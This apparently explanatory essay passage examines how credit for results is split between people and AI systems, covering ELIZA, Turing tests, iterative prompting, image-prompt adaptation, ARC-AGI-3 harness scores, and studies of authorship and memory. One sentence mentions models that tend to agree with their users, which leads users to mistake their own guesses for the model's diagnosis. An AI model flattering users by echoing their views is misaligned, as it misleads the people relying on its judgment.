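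Historians also have questions about the written record. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) describes efforts since 2021 to find out who took part in the published conversation. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that it became famous as a chatbot only later. On his view, users made sense of its replies the way people ordinarily interpret everything, which requires no delusion.

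The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term "ELIZA effect", found that some users tried to expose the program as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it, to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. Such users may not be deceived at all, but someone who later reads the transcript could easily be, because the questions ELIZA would have failed are missing.

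### ELIZA in Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Jones and Bergen have run several such tests with a modern copy of ELIZA among the partners. They recruited volunteers through social media for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they paid participants and assigned them to roles at random. In both tests, each judge talked to one partner at a time.

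In the third test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges talked to a person and an AI system side by side and chose which one they thought was human. A judge guessing at random would choose the AI half the time. Some models had only brief instructions to appear human, while others had a longer prompt describing a character to play. The table shows how often judges took each partner for a human.

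| Partner | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% (best prompt) | 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 50% (best prompt) | 54% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | not tested | not tested | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | not tested | not tested | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, brief instructions | not tested | not tested | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, character to play | not tested | not tested | 56% |
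| GPT-4.5, character to play | not tested | not tested | 73% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | compared directly with each AI |

ELIZA thus fooled between a fifth and a quarter of judges each time, roughly as many as GPT-4o did with brief instructions. Even these figures may exaggerate how convincing it was, since some judges may have been guessing. If 44% of judges had guessed at random and the rest had always recognised ELIZA, 22% would still have judged it human.

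The judges' reasons suggest that many did think about whether ELIZA was human, but not in the way the ELIZA effect would predict. In the 2023 test, some considered it "too bad" to be a current AI model. In 2025, one judge chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic, and another doubted that an AI would be so rude. A third chose ELIZA, hoping that a real human wouldn't be so hostile. This apparently referred to the other partner, who was a person. People now expect chatbots to be wordy and helpful, and ELIZA was neither. Its rudeness may have come from the script. Under the published rules, its answer to anyone who asks its name is that it is "not interested in names". That might suit a therapist steering a patient back to the subject, but it is odd in a casual chat.

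In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), new judges, some of them people and others language models, read 500 transcripts from the earlier website games. Like the original judges, they seldom took ELIZA for a human. The new judges had typed none of the conversation, so they had no words of their own to credit to the program. Since both groups were seldom fooled, taking part in the conversation can't have made a very large difference.

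Still, these tests are a weak check on Weizenbaum's explanation. He noted that ELIZA worked best when users had been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. The judges, unlike his secretary, were looking for signs of a machine, and they had no reason to assume that an evasive answer served a therapeutic purpose.

### Feeling understood and giving away credit

People who discuss the ELIZA effect often conflate two mistakes. One is attributing feelings or understanding to a program, and the other is crediting it with ideas the user supplied. A man who types out his troubles and feels that ELIZA cares about them makes the first mistake, but he makes the second only if he also thinks ELIZA came up with an idea that was his own.

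There is fairly good evidence that people attribute feelings or understanding to computers, although the anecdotes alone would not establish it. The judge who found ELIZA sarcastic had read an attitude into stock phrases. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University developed a broader thesis, "computers are social actors", which holds that people apply social habits such as politeness to computers even though they know these are machines. In one experiment, people rated a computer more highly when that computer asked for the ratings than when a different one did. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the study some thirty years later and did not find this effect with desktop computers, so the habit may fade as a technology becomes familiar.

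It is also hard to say how mistaken users are when they feel understood. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is enough, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. Someone who only wanted prompts to keep talking may have got what they needed from ELIZA.

There is much less evidence that users credited ELIZA with their own ideas. The transcripts show that users supplied nearly all the content, but not that they believed ELIZA had supplied it. The user in the sample conversation presumably knew who had brought up the boyfriend. Misplaced credit is more likely with the question about bullies, since a user who saw a connection between the father and the boyfriend could easily have believed that ELIZA saw it first.

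An experimenter could settle this by asking users after a conversation who introduced each idea and checking their answers against the log. Weizenbaum proposed related experiments in 1966. He wanted to tell people they were talking to a machine and find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. He also considered making its replies gradually worse to see when people stopped finding them credible. According to Shrager, he never used ELIZA for such research. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who was interested in how chatbot users have to make sense of the replies themselves, did work in this area but never published it.

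The best evidence so far that people credit others for their own work this way comes from the "Clever Hands" experiments, in which students credited an uninformed partner with about a third of the influence over their own answers. ELIZA shows how a program could lead people to make the same mistake, but nobody measured whether its users did.

Some people did have high expectations of such programs. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer terminals offering psychotherapy, an idea Weizenbaum found obscene. Sagan's idea was not necessarily an overestimate of capability, because a program that gets people to talk about their problems might help some of them without understanding what they say. Finding out whether it would help requires a clinical trial, since neither the transcripts nor the Turing tests can show this.

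### What changes with modern models

Modern language models contribute their own content. The student who told a chatbot that its method counted some cases twice got back a corrected formula she had not typed. If she had typed "You count some cases twice" to ELIZA, its first reply under the published rules would have been "We were discussing you – not me". Crediting the user with all the subject matter is nearly right for ELIZA but badly underrates a modern chatbot. Current models can also follow long conversations and refer back to earlier points, although Shrager compared language models to ELIZA, saying that both get lost when a conversation changes direction.

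Like ELIZA's users, people who use current models still choose the topic, supply the facts and fill in whatever a vague reply leaves open. Someone who describes a problem and includes a guess at its cause may get the guess back in better prose and mistake it for the model's own diagnosis. This is more likely if the model tends to agree with its users. Unlike ELIZA, however, a current model might have reached the same diagnosis without the guess, so reading the transcript is no longer enough to tell who deserves the credit. The user can check by starting a new conversation and describing the problem without the guess.

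ELIZA's scriptwriter also has a modern counterpart in the person who writes a model's prompt. In the 2025 Turing test, GPT-4.5 passed for human in 36% of games with brief instructions, and in 73% when the prompt told it to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang. Jones and Bergen ask whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's successes were also due to its programmers, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way without the prompt. This is a good reason to credit GPT-4.5 with the ability to pass when suitably prompted, but the 36% figure is the relevant one for judging how the model will do without that character.

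## Prompts and test setups that raise a model's score

The prompt that had GPT-4.5 play an introverted teenager was finished before any judge took part. Most people, by contrast, keep prompting after they have read the first answer. They point out a mistake, ask for another attempt and stop when the reply looks right. Their corrections and their choice of when to stop help produce the correct answer, but because it is in the model's words, the model can seem to have solved the problem with only a little encouragement.

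In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024), a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies automated planning, compared sessions in which a person prompts a model until it gets the right answer to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. In his view, the model only guesses, and a person who can tell right solutions from wrong ones steers it towards the answer, perhaps without meaning to. He thought the credit for any resulting accuracy belonged "squarely" to the person.

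He asked three questions about any result that someone gets by prompting a model repeatedly:

- Does a person write the follow-up prompts, or does a program?
- Who certifies that the final answer is correct?
- Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or do they only tell the model to try again?

The example of the student who caught the chatbot's double counting fails on all three, because she wrote the follow-up, judged the answer and told the chatbot where its error was.

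A person can raise a model's score a lot by confirming when an answer is right, even if they add no knowledge of their own. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a person who recognises the right answer allows it up to five attempts. The chance that all five fail is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so the pair succeeds 87% of the time, compared with 33% for the model on a single attempt.

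A program that replaces the person could also pass on hints if it has access to the answer key. But other people can inspect the program and run it again, which they can't do with a person's intuition about when to object. Kambhampati preferred to send the model criticisms from a *plan verifier*, a program that checks whether each step of a plan is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. He also considered letting the model criticise itself, but two studies from his laboratory found that this made results worse, because the models of the time rejected correct solutions and accepted wrong ones.

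A person who only tells a model whether its plan works should not get all the credit for the plan. The horse Clever Hans tapped his way up through the numbers, so a signal to stop gave him the whole answer. If a question has four possible answers, anyone who hears "no" three times is left with the right one. But there are an enormous number of possible twenty-step plans, and a bare "no" rules out only one of them. A model that finds a working plan within five attempts has done most of the searching itself, even if a person had to recognise the plan. The person contributes much more by identifying the error, as in "No, the red block is still under the blue one."

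An experimenter could adapt Pfungst's test to measure how much prompters steer a model, by comparing prompters who know the answer with prompters who don't. Kambhampati reported no such comparison, so he gives a good reason to distrust prompting by people who know the answer, but no estimate of how often it misleads people.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati also made the much broader claim that language models do not plan or reason at all. He thought they did "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together answers from patterns in their training text.

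He had some evidence for this at the time. From 2022 his group tested OpenAI's models on standard planning problems, including Blocks World, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. The group then gave the objects and actions unfamiliar names but left the problems otherwise unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning software had no trouble. This suggests that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording.

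The claim no longer holds for later models. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests planning as one of four skills, and its games contain no words, letters or numbers that a model could recognise. Players get no instructions and have to work out the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Kambhampati tested models that answered almost immediately, whereas recent ones reason at length before they act.

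The warning about prompting applies even if models can plan, because any model that sometimes fails will score higher if somebody who knows the answer discards its failures. The possible error shrinks as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time on its first attempt, a helpful person can add at most five percentage points to its score.

However, the warning's original target was badly chosen. In a 2023 version of the essay in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati applied the warning to "chain of thought prompting". That term usually means getting a model to write out its steps, which a user can do without knowing the solution. The 2024 version mentions only people who prompt a model iteratively.

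### Dividing the credit for better images

Users also get better results without secret knowledge, by learning what to type. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters when people switch to a better model. It is the clearest measurement in this area of how much credit belongs to users and how much to the model's improvement.

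The experiment ran online in December 2023. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a photograph of a building or a piece of graphic design, and tried to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the generator had no memory of earlier attempts. Each participant received $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. After excluding people who had not completed the task properly, the researchers had 1,893 participants and about 18,500 prompts.

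The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems, without telling them which. Some used DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model, and some used its successor DALL-E 3. The third group also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts first. (This was OpenAI's default. In the second group the researchers used a hidden instruction to suppress the rewriting, which mostly worked.)

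To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and used CLIP, a neural network, to measure how similar each one was to the target. People who used DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on average than people who used DALL-E 2, a modest improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the extra words were as descriptive as the rest.

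The better scores could therefore have come from the better model or from the better prompts. To separate the two, the researchers took the prompts people had written for each model and ran them on both. They then split the gain as follows:

Model's part = (old prompts run on DALL-E 3) − (old prompts run on DALL-E 2)

Users' part = (new prompts run on DALL-E 3) − (old prompts run on DALL-E 3)

The "new" prompts were written by different people than the old ones, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The table shows each combination's average score relative to old prompts on the old model.

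| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Upgrading the model while keeping the old prompts produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. Jahani and colleagues attribute the other 49% to users who changed their prompts to suit the new model.

This split depends on which change comes first. If users had changed their prompts before upgrading, the new prompts would have added only 0.0020, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the model would have added the other 0.0144. Shapley's formula, which averages the two orders, gives the model about 70% of the gain and the users about 30%. The researchers' order is sensible, since people can hardly adapt to a model they haven't used, but users account for half the gain only in that order. Most of the users' contribution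 required both the longer prompts and the new model.

The near-even split is also imprecise. The estimate for the users' part, 0.0079, has a p-value of 0.024. This implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the users' part could be anywhere from a small fraction of the gain to most of it.

Users improved their prompts by trial and error after seeing what DALL-E 3 produced, so the model's output helped shape the prompts that now count as the users' contribution. The researchers found no significant difference between strong and weak performers in how much they gained from adapting their prompts, although the weaker ones benefited more from the model upgrade itself.

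People whose prompts GPT-4 automatically rewrote still did better than the DALL-E 2 group, but their advantage was 58% smaller than that of people whose prompts reached DALL-E 3 largely unchanged. The researchers found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. These changes might make an image prettier, but they don't help someone trying to copy a particular picture. Participants didn't know about the rewriting, so they could easily have blamed DALL-E 3 or themselves. Hidden software can therefore lead people to underrate a model as well as overrate it.

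These percentages describe the gain from one upgrade, on one copying task, within a single session of under half an hour, and they could differ in other human-AI work. They also don't measure how much credit the user and the model each deserve for a finished image, because the comparison starts from people who were already writing prompts for a working model. A newer image generator might need less careful instructions, which would shrink the users' part, or follow long ones more faithfully, which would increase it. The method will stay useful longer than the percentages, because anyone who has saved the prompts can run them on both models and fill in the same four cells.

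### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Benchmarks usually remove the individual user, but somebody still has to write the software that connects the model to the test, and that software can greatly affect the score. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup.

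In each game the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and then sees what changed. The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful human needed, divided by the number the model needed, then squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A total of 70.3% could therefore mean that the model finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human, or that it failed some levels completely, so the total isn't the percentage of games the model could solve.

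ARC Prize's testing policy describes both setups. The *standard harness* is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The *provider adapter* uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long (*compaction*).

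OpenAI had drawn attention to these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also cut off the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, the score on the public demonstration games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

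ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2, point the same way. This is how it scored at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

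Extra effort made a large difference with the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Oddly, with the standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

Kambhampati's questions help show why this case differs from Clever Hans. The adapter is a program that adds no knowledge about the game and carries forward only what came from the model or the game. The game itself determines whether a level is complete. Other setups contribute much more, as the scores on the public games show.

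| Setup | What it adds | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | The model's own brief notes | 13.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| OpenAI's two settings | The model's past reasoning, and summaries | 38.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Schema | A procedure for working out the rules | 95.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human replay | Recorded human play | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, which has the model write down the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and then use it to plan. The researchers did not change the model itself, but people designed this procedure and decided that any game with a score below 80% should get a second run at a higher reasoning effort, with the better score counting. Choosing the better run requires knowing the scores, so this is a small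 amount of the help Kambhampati worried about.

The ARC Prize Foundation built the human replay setup to demonstrate that a high score on the public games does not require any intelligence in the machine. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also describes a less obvious problem with a setup that researchers at Duke University built while looking at a few of the games. This setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could therefore read the grid and play well when it had a suitable strategy, but the strategy came from people and did not work on every game.

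ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a system called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. There is a detailed account of what it did in one game, a maze with guards. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. It wrote a fourth to check those predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such help. That seems right as a description of the score, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a person solved the maze for Astra. The system's designers gave it the ability to run code, but it wrote the programs itself.

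Dividing credit among the parts of a setup is harder still. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using a freely available model. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. It also used additional training and several techniques for fitting a large model onto one graphics processor. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. Calculating exact Shapley shares for ten components would require a score for each of the 1,024 combinations. At nine hours per run, the limit for that entry, this would take more than a year on one machine.

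### Which score measures the model

ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on the scores but disagree about their purpose. ARC Prize originally planned to publish only scores achieved without a special setup on its official leaderboard, because it wanted to test how a model copes with something its designers had not prepared it for, not the human ingenuity behind the surrounding software. When OpenAI published its higher score in July, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface.

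OpenAI argues that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation, because the settings and prompts always affect the result. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and lets them keep it in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. It therefore argues that the standard harness tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and most users will never encounter. OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the game screen, and said this made the model's poor results on simple puzzles hard to believe.

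The comparison with people favours OpenAI on one point, because human testers remember their plans between key presses and preserving a model's reasoning makes the conditions more alike. But the adapter makes it harder to compare companies, since each provider's features differ, and outsiders cannot read the hidden reasoning it preserves.

The setup also affects which model comes first. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness in November with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for all three, with GPT-6.2 first at 100% and Fable 5.2 and Argon almost level at 97.7% and 97.5%. A buyer could reasonably use either list. The standard scores separate the models more clearly, but some of that separation may reflect how well each model performs without its private reasoning.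 The higher scores are too close to 100% to distinguish the models.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them, but the labels are easily dropped when a score is quoted. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the setup in that sentence. A reader who compares this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% will think that two months of progress added 92 points. On the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That 55-point gain is still enormous, but the other 37 points appeared when ARC Prize changed the setup.

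The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposite mistake in its headline by giving the adapter all the credit. An adapter with no model attached would score nothing, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings. The adapter added 29.7 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Shapley's formula credits the adapter with half of that gain, or about 15 points, and the model with its minimal interface with the remaining 85 points of the score.

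Neither score measures how much the model's performance depends on its training data. A developer could train a model on large numbers of generated games similar to those in the benchmark, which would raise its score without helping much on other tasks. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. ARC Prize therefore keeps most of its games private, which prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train models on similar games.

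### Testing models with the tools people use

Almost nobody uses a model on its own. ChatGPT's memory features are on by default, and programmers usually let a model run code and read the error messages. A score that includes those features is more useful to somebody deciding whether to buy such a product, and a test that removes them may underrate what the buyer will get. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings that match real use.

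This is a good argument for testing a model with a setup its users will have, but a much weaker one for quoting whichever setup gives the highest score. The Duke system was very good at one game and useless at another, so a customer with a third game would have learned little from the 97.1%. The typical user is also hard to define. In the image experiment, someone who switched to DALL-E 3 but kept their old prompts would have got about half the improvement of someone used to the new model.

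People worried about a model's misuse have another reason to look beyond its bare score, because others can build better setups after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% when it came out in July 2026. Within weeks, it scored 95.4% on the public games using Schema, with no change to the model itself. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the public games are a different and more exposed set, but the official score would still have been a poor estimate of what the model could be made to do.

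The line between model and setup also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first used to get GPT-3 to reason in steps. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and built it into o1, which reasons before answering without being asked. Step-by-step reasoning that had depended on the prompter became part of the model's solo baseline.

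## Shared writing: who gets the credit and who remembers

Engineers can find out what a test setup contributes by running the same model without it, but nobody can do this with an essay that a person and a chatbot have already written together. Anyone dividing the credit has to rely on opinions about what an AI deserves, on the writer's memory, or on a log of the conversation if one exists, and these often lead to different conclusions.

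### Less credit for the same contribution

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Respondents imagined writing a text at work with a partner. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them an AI system as the partner and the other 78 a colleague. For each of 17 things the partner might do, respondents rated how they would share authorship, on a scale from −3 (respondent is sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (partner is sole author).

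The table gives the average scores for eight of the contributions. The researchers call an effect size below 0.3 small and one between 0.3 and 0.5 moderate.

| What the partner does | AI | Colleague | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | 0.47 |
| Revises organisation and structure | −2.10 | −1.56 | 0.36 |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | 0.14 (not significant) |
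| Writes half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Turns notes into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Writes the full text | 2.05 | 2.70 | 0.31 |
| Writes a complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Respondents gave the AI less credit than the colleague for 15 of the 17 contributions. Eleven of these differences were statistically significant, six of them small and five moderate. When the partner wrote half the text, respondents on average rated a colleague as an equal co-author but an AI as a secondary author. The gap was widest for spelling and grammar, which one respondent said was not really a contribution because a spellchecker can do it.

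Part of the discount may be a fair estimate of who did more. One respondent gave the human author slightly more weight because somebody has to choose a model and write the prompts, which isn't necessary when working with a colleague. The results for complete texts fit this explanation. An AI got less credit than a colleague for writing one on request, but not for writing one on its own initiative.

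Most of the other reasons had little to do with how much the AI had done. Respondents said that a person is accountable for the text, that writing takes people effort, and that readers can't follow up with an AI. One thought that the point of attribution is to decide who gets paid. The respondents all worked at one company, and almost a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. They were also judging imagined cases, so their opinions may not match what people do with a real document.

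### The ghostwriter effect and earlier experiments

Fiona Draxler and colleagues studied people who wrote postcards to a friend with AI help. According to He and colleagues' summary, participants did not feel that they owned or had authored the AI's text, but they were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's. Draxler's team called this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. Many participants nonetheless thought that disclosing AI contributions should be mandatory (43.3% in one study and 61.5% in another). Since the writers knew where the words had come from, the friend who received the postcard would be the one to misattribute them.

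In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content*, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore how much credit or blame someone deserved for producing something useful or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a model trained on that person's own earlier writing, or with no AI. Respondents generally gave users more credit for useful work from the personalised model than from the ordinary one. For harmful work, the type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China.

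Other experiments have varied how people see the machine. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) examined the case of a computer-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,500. People who thought of the AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility for the art, and describing the AI as a tool or as an agent changed how people divided responsibility. In the 1990s, Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass found that people who worked with a computer tended to take credit for success and blame the computer for failure. They did this less when the computer's messages suggested a personality like their own.

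Across these experiments, the same work could earn different credit depending on who or what people thought the partner was. But credit in this sense is partly a moral judgment about what a partner deserves, and people can refuse it on principle without being wrong about the facts. He and colleagues told their respondents exactly what the partner had contributed, so mistaken beliefs about who did what cannot explain much of the lower credit given to AI. Someone may trust an AI to catch every spelling error and still give it no credit for correcting them, because it makes no effort and can't answer for the result.

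### The AI Memory Gap

To find out whether people know who did what, a researcher has to record the work and question the writers later. Nobody did this with ELIZA's users. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, did it with 184 adults in the United States and Britain and a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant saw eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and entered five ideas for solving each one, in one to three keywords. The chatbot was available for every other problem.
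2. Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, with the chatbot available for every other sentence. This produced all four combinations of ideas and sentences with and without AI.
3. About six days later, they saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said which ones they remembered working on. The original keywords did not appear.
4. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence.

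The software stopped participants working alone from using the chatbot or pasting any text, and it let those working with the chatbot only paste its output and delete parts of it. At the start of the second session, fewer than one in ten participants guessed that it would be about remembering their earlier work.

The table shows how often participants named the right source, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. Guessing would give 50%.

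| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants misattributed credit most often when the chatbot had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence themselves. They claimed the idea as their own in 62% of these cases. When the roles were reversed, they credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas. They seem to have assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea, which is a natural guess because they could see only the sentence.

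If the four rows are weighted equally, participants claimed about four in ten of the AI-supported ideas as their own and credited the AI with about two in ten of their own ideas. This resembles the overclaiming that Ross and Sicoly found among married couples. For sentences, the two errors were about equally common, at roughly 15% each.

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. To separate these from memories, Zindulka and colleagues used a *multinomial processing tree*, which treats each answer as the end of a chain of hidden steps. A participant first recognises a sentence or fails to. Having recognised it, they remember the source with probability *s*. If they don't remember, they guess, and they guess "with AI" with probability *g*. Among recognised sentences, the chances of a correct answer are therefore:

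Right when AI helped = s + (1 − s) × g

Right when AI did not help = s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

For ideas, the researchers estimated *s* at 0.39 and *g* at 0.43, so participants would correctly identify the source of about 65% of AI-supported ideas and 74% of their own. For sentences, the estimates were 0.62 and 0.60, which give 85% and 77%. Participants remembered the source of only about two in five of the ideas they recognised. When they guessed, they tended to claim ideas for themselves and credit sentences to the AI.

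These estimates average over quite different situations. The model assumes people remember and guess in the same way in all four conditions, so it cannot reproduce the 37.7% in the table. A version that handled ideas and sentences together did not fit the data. The figures for memory may also be too high, because 58% of participants said writing style could help them identify the source, and the model does not separate correct inferences from memories.

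Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the condition with the most errors about ideas, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average and tended to be very slightly more confident when they were wrong.

Some of the apparent errors may be defensible, because the researchers recorded whether the chatbot was in use, not who first had the idea. A participant who typed an idea into the chatbot and pasted back a tidier version would be marked wrong for claiming the idea. The experiment also tested people without their chat histories, which many users could normally look up.

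### Tracing decisions with CoTrace

Asking whether an idea came from the person or the AI leaves out how each influences the other. If a chatbot drafts a travel plan and the user, seeing how full it is, asks for a rest after lunch, the request is the user's but the draft prompted it. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence with CoTrace, a program that uses language models to analyse a saved conversation.

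CoTrace represents each goal as a desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, plus a list of requirements that someone could check, such as a rest stop after lunch. It works in four stages:

1. It identifies the outcomes and splits every message into small actions, such as asking for something or setting a limit. It labels each action as shaping the goals, carrying them out, or neither.
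2. It lists the requirements for each outcome and records who created, revised or deleted them.
3. For each requirement, it searches for actions that may have influenced it and judges whether the connection is direct, implicit or absent.
4. It turns these judgments into influence scores and adds them up for each speaker and role.

A speaker's goal-shaping contribution to a requirement is the sum of the influence scores of all their goal-shaping actions. Kim and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found the program's judgments more than 90% accurate, but they still describe the scores as estimates, not a true measure of responsibility.

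They applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the task, users did 75–89% of the goal shaping, while the models did 96–99% of the execution. The models influenced details more than overall aims. In chat conversations, the models contributed 33% of the requirements in academic writing and 47% in data analysis. So an observer who credits the user with every decision would be roughly right about the aims but quite wrong about the specifics.

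Kim and colleagues also compared these traces with people's own beliefs. Ten frequent AI users planned a trip with a language model, then rated on a five-point scale how much they and the model had each shaped the goals and carried out the work. They repeated the ratings after seeing CoTrace's analysis.

| What participants rated | Average change |
|---|---|
| Own part in carrying out the work | −1.8 |
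| Model's part in carrying out the work | +0.5 |
| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 |
| Model's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 |

The participants' largest correction was to their estimate of their own share of the work. Nine of the ten said the tool had helped them notice something new, often a small choice the model had made without instructions. One agreed with the final results but admitted, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues' project page quotes another who was surprised by the indirect influence.

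Yet participants on average lowered their ratings of the model's part in shaping the goals. Individual ratings moved by 1.6 points on average, with large changes in both directions. With only ten participants, the overall drop is weak evidence. Participants may also have adjusted their answers to match the numbers on the screen. A comparison group that only reread the conversation would have helped to rule this out.

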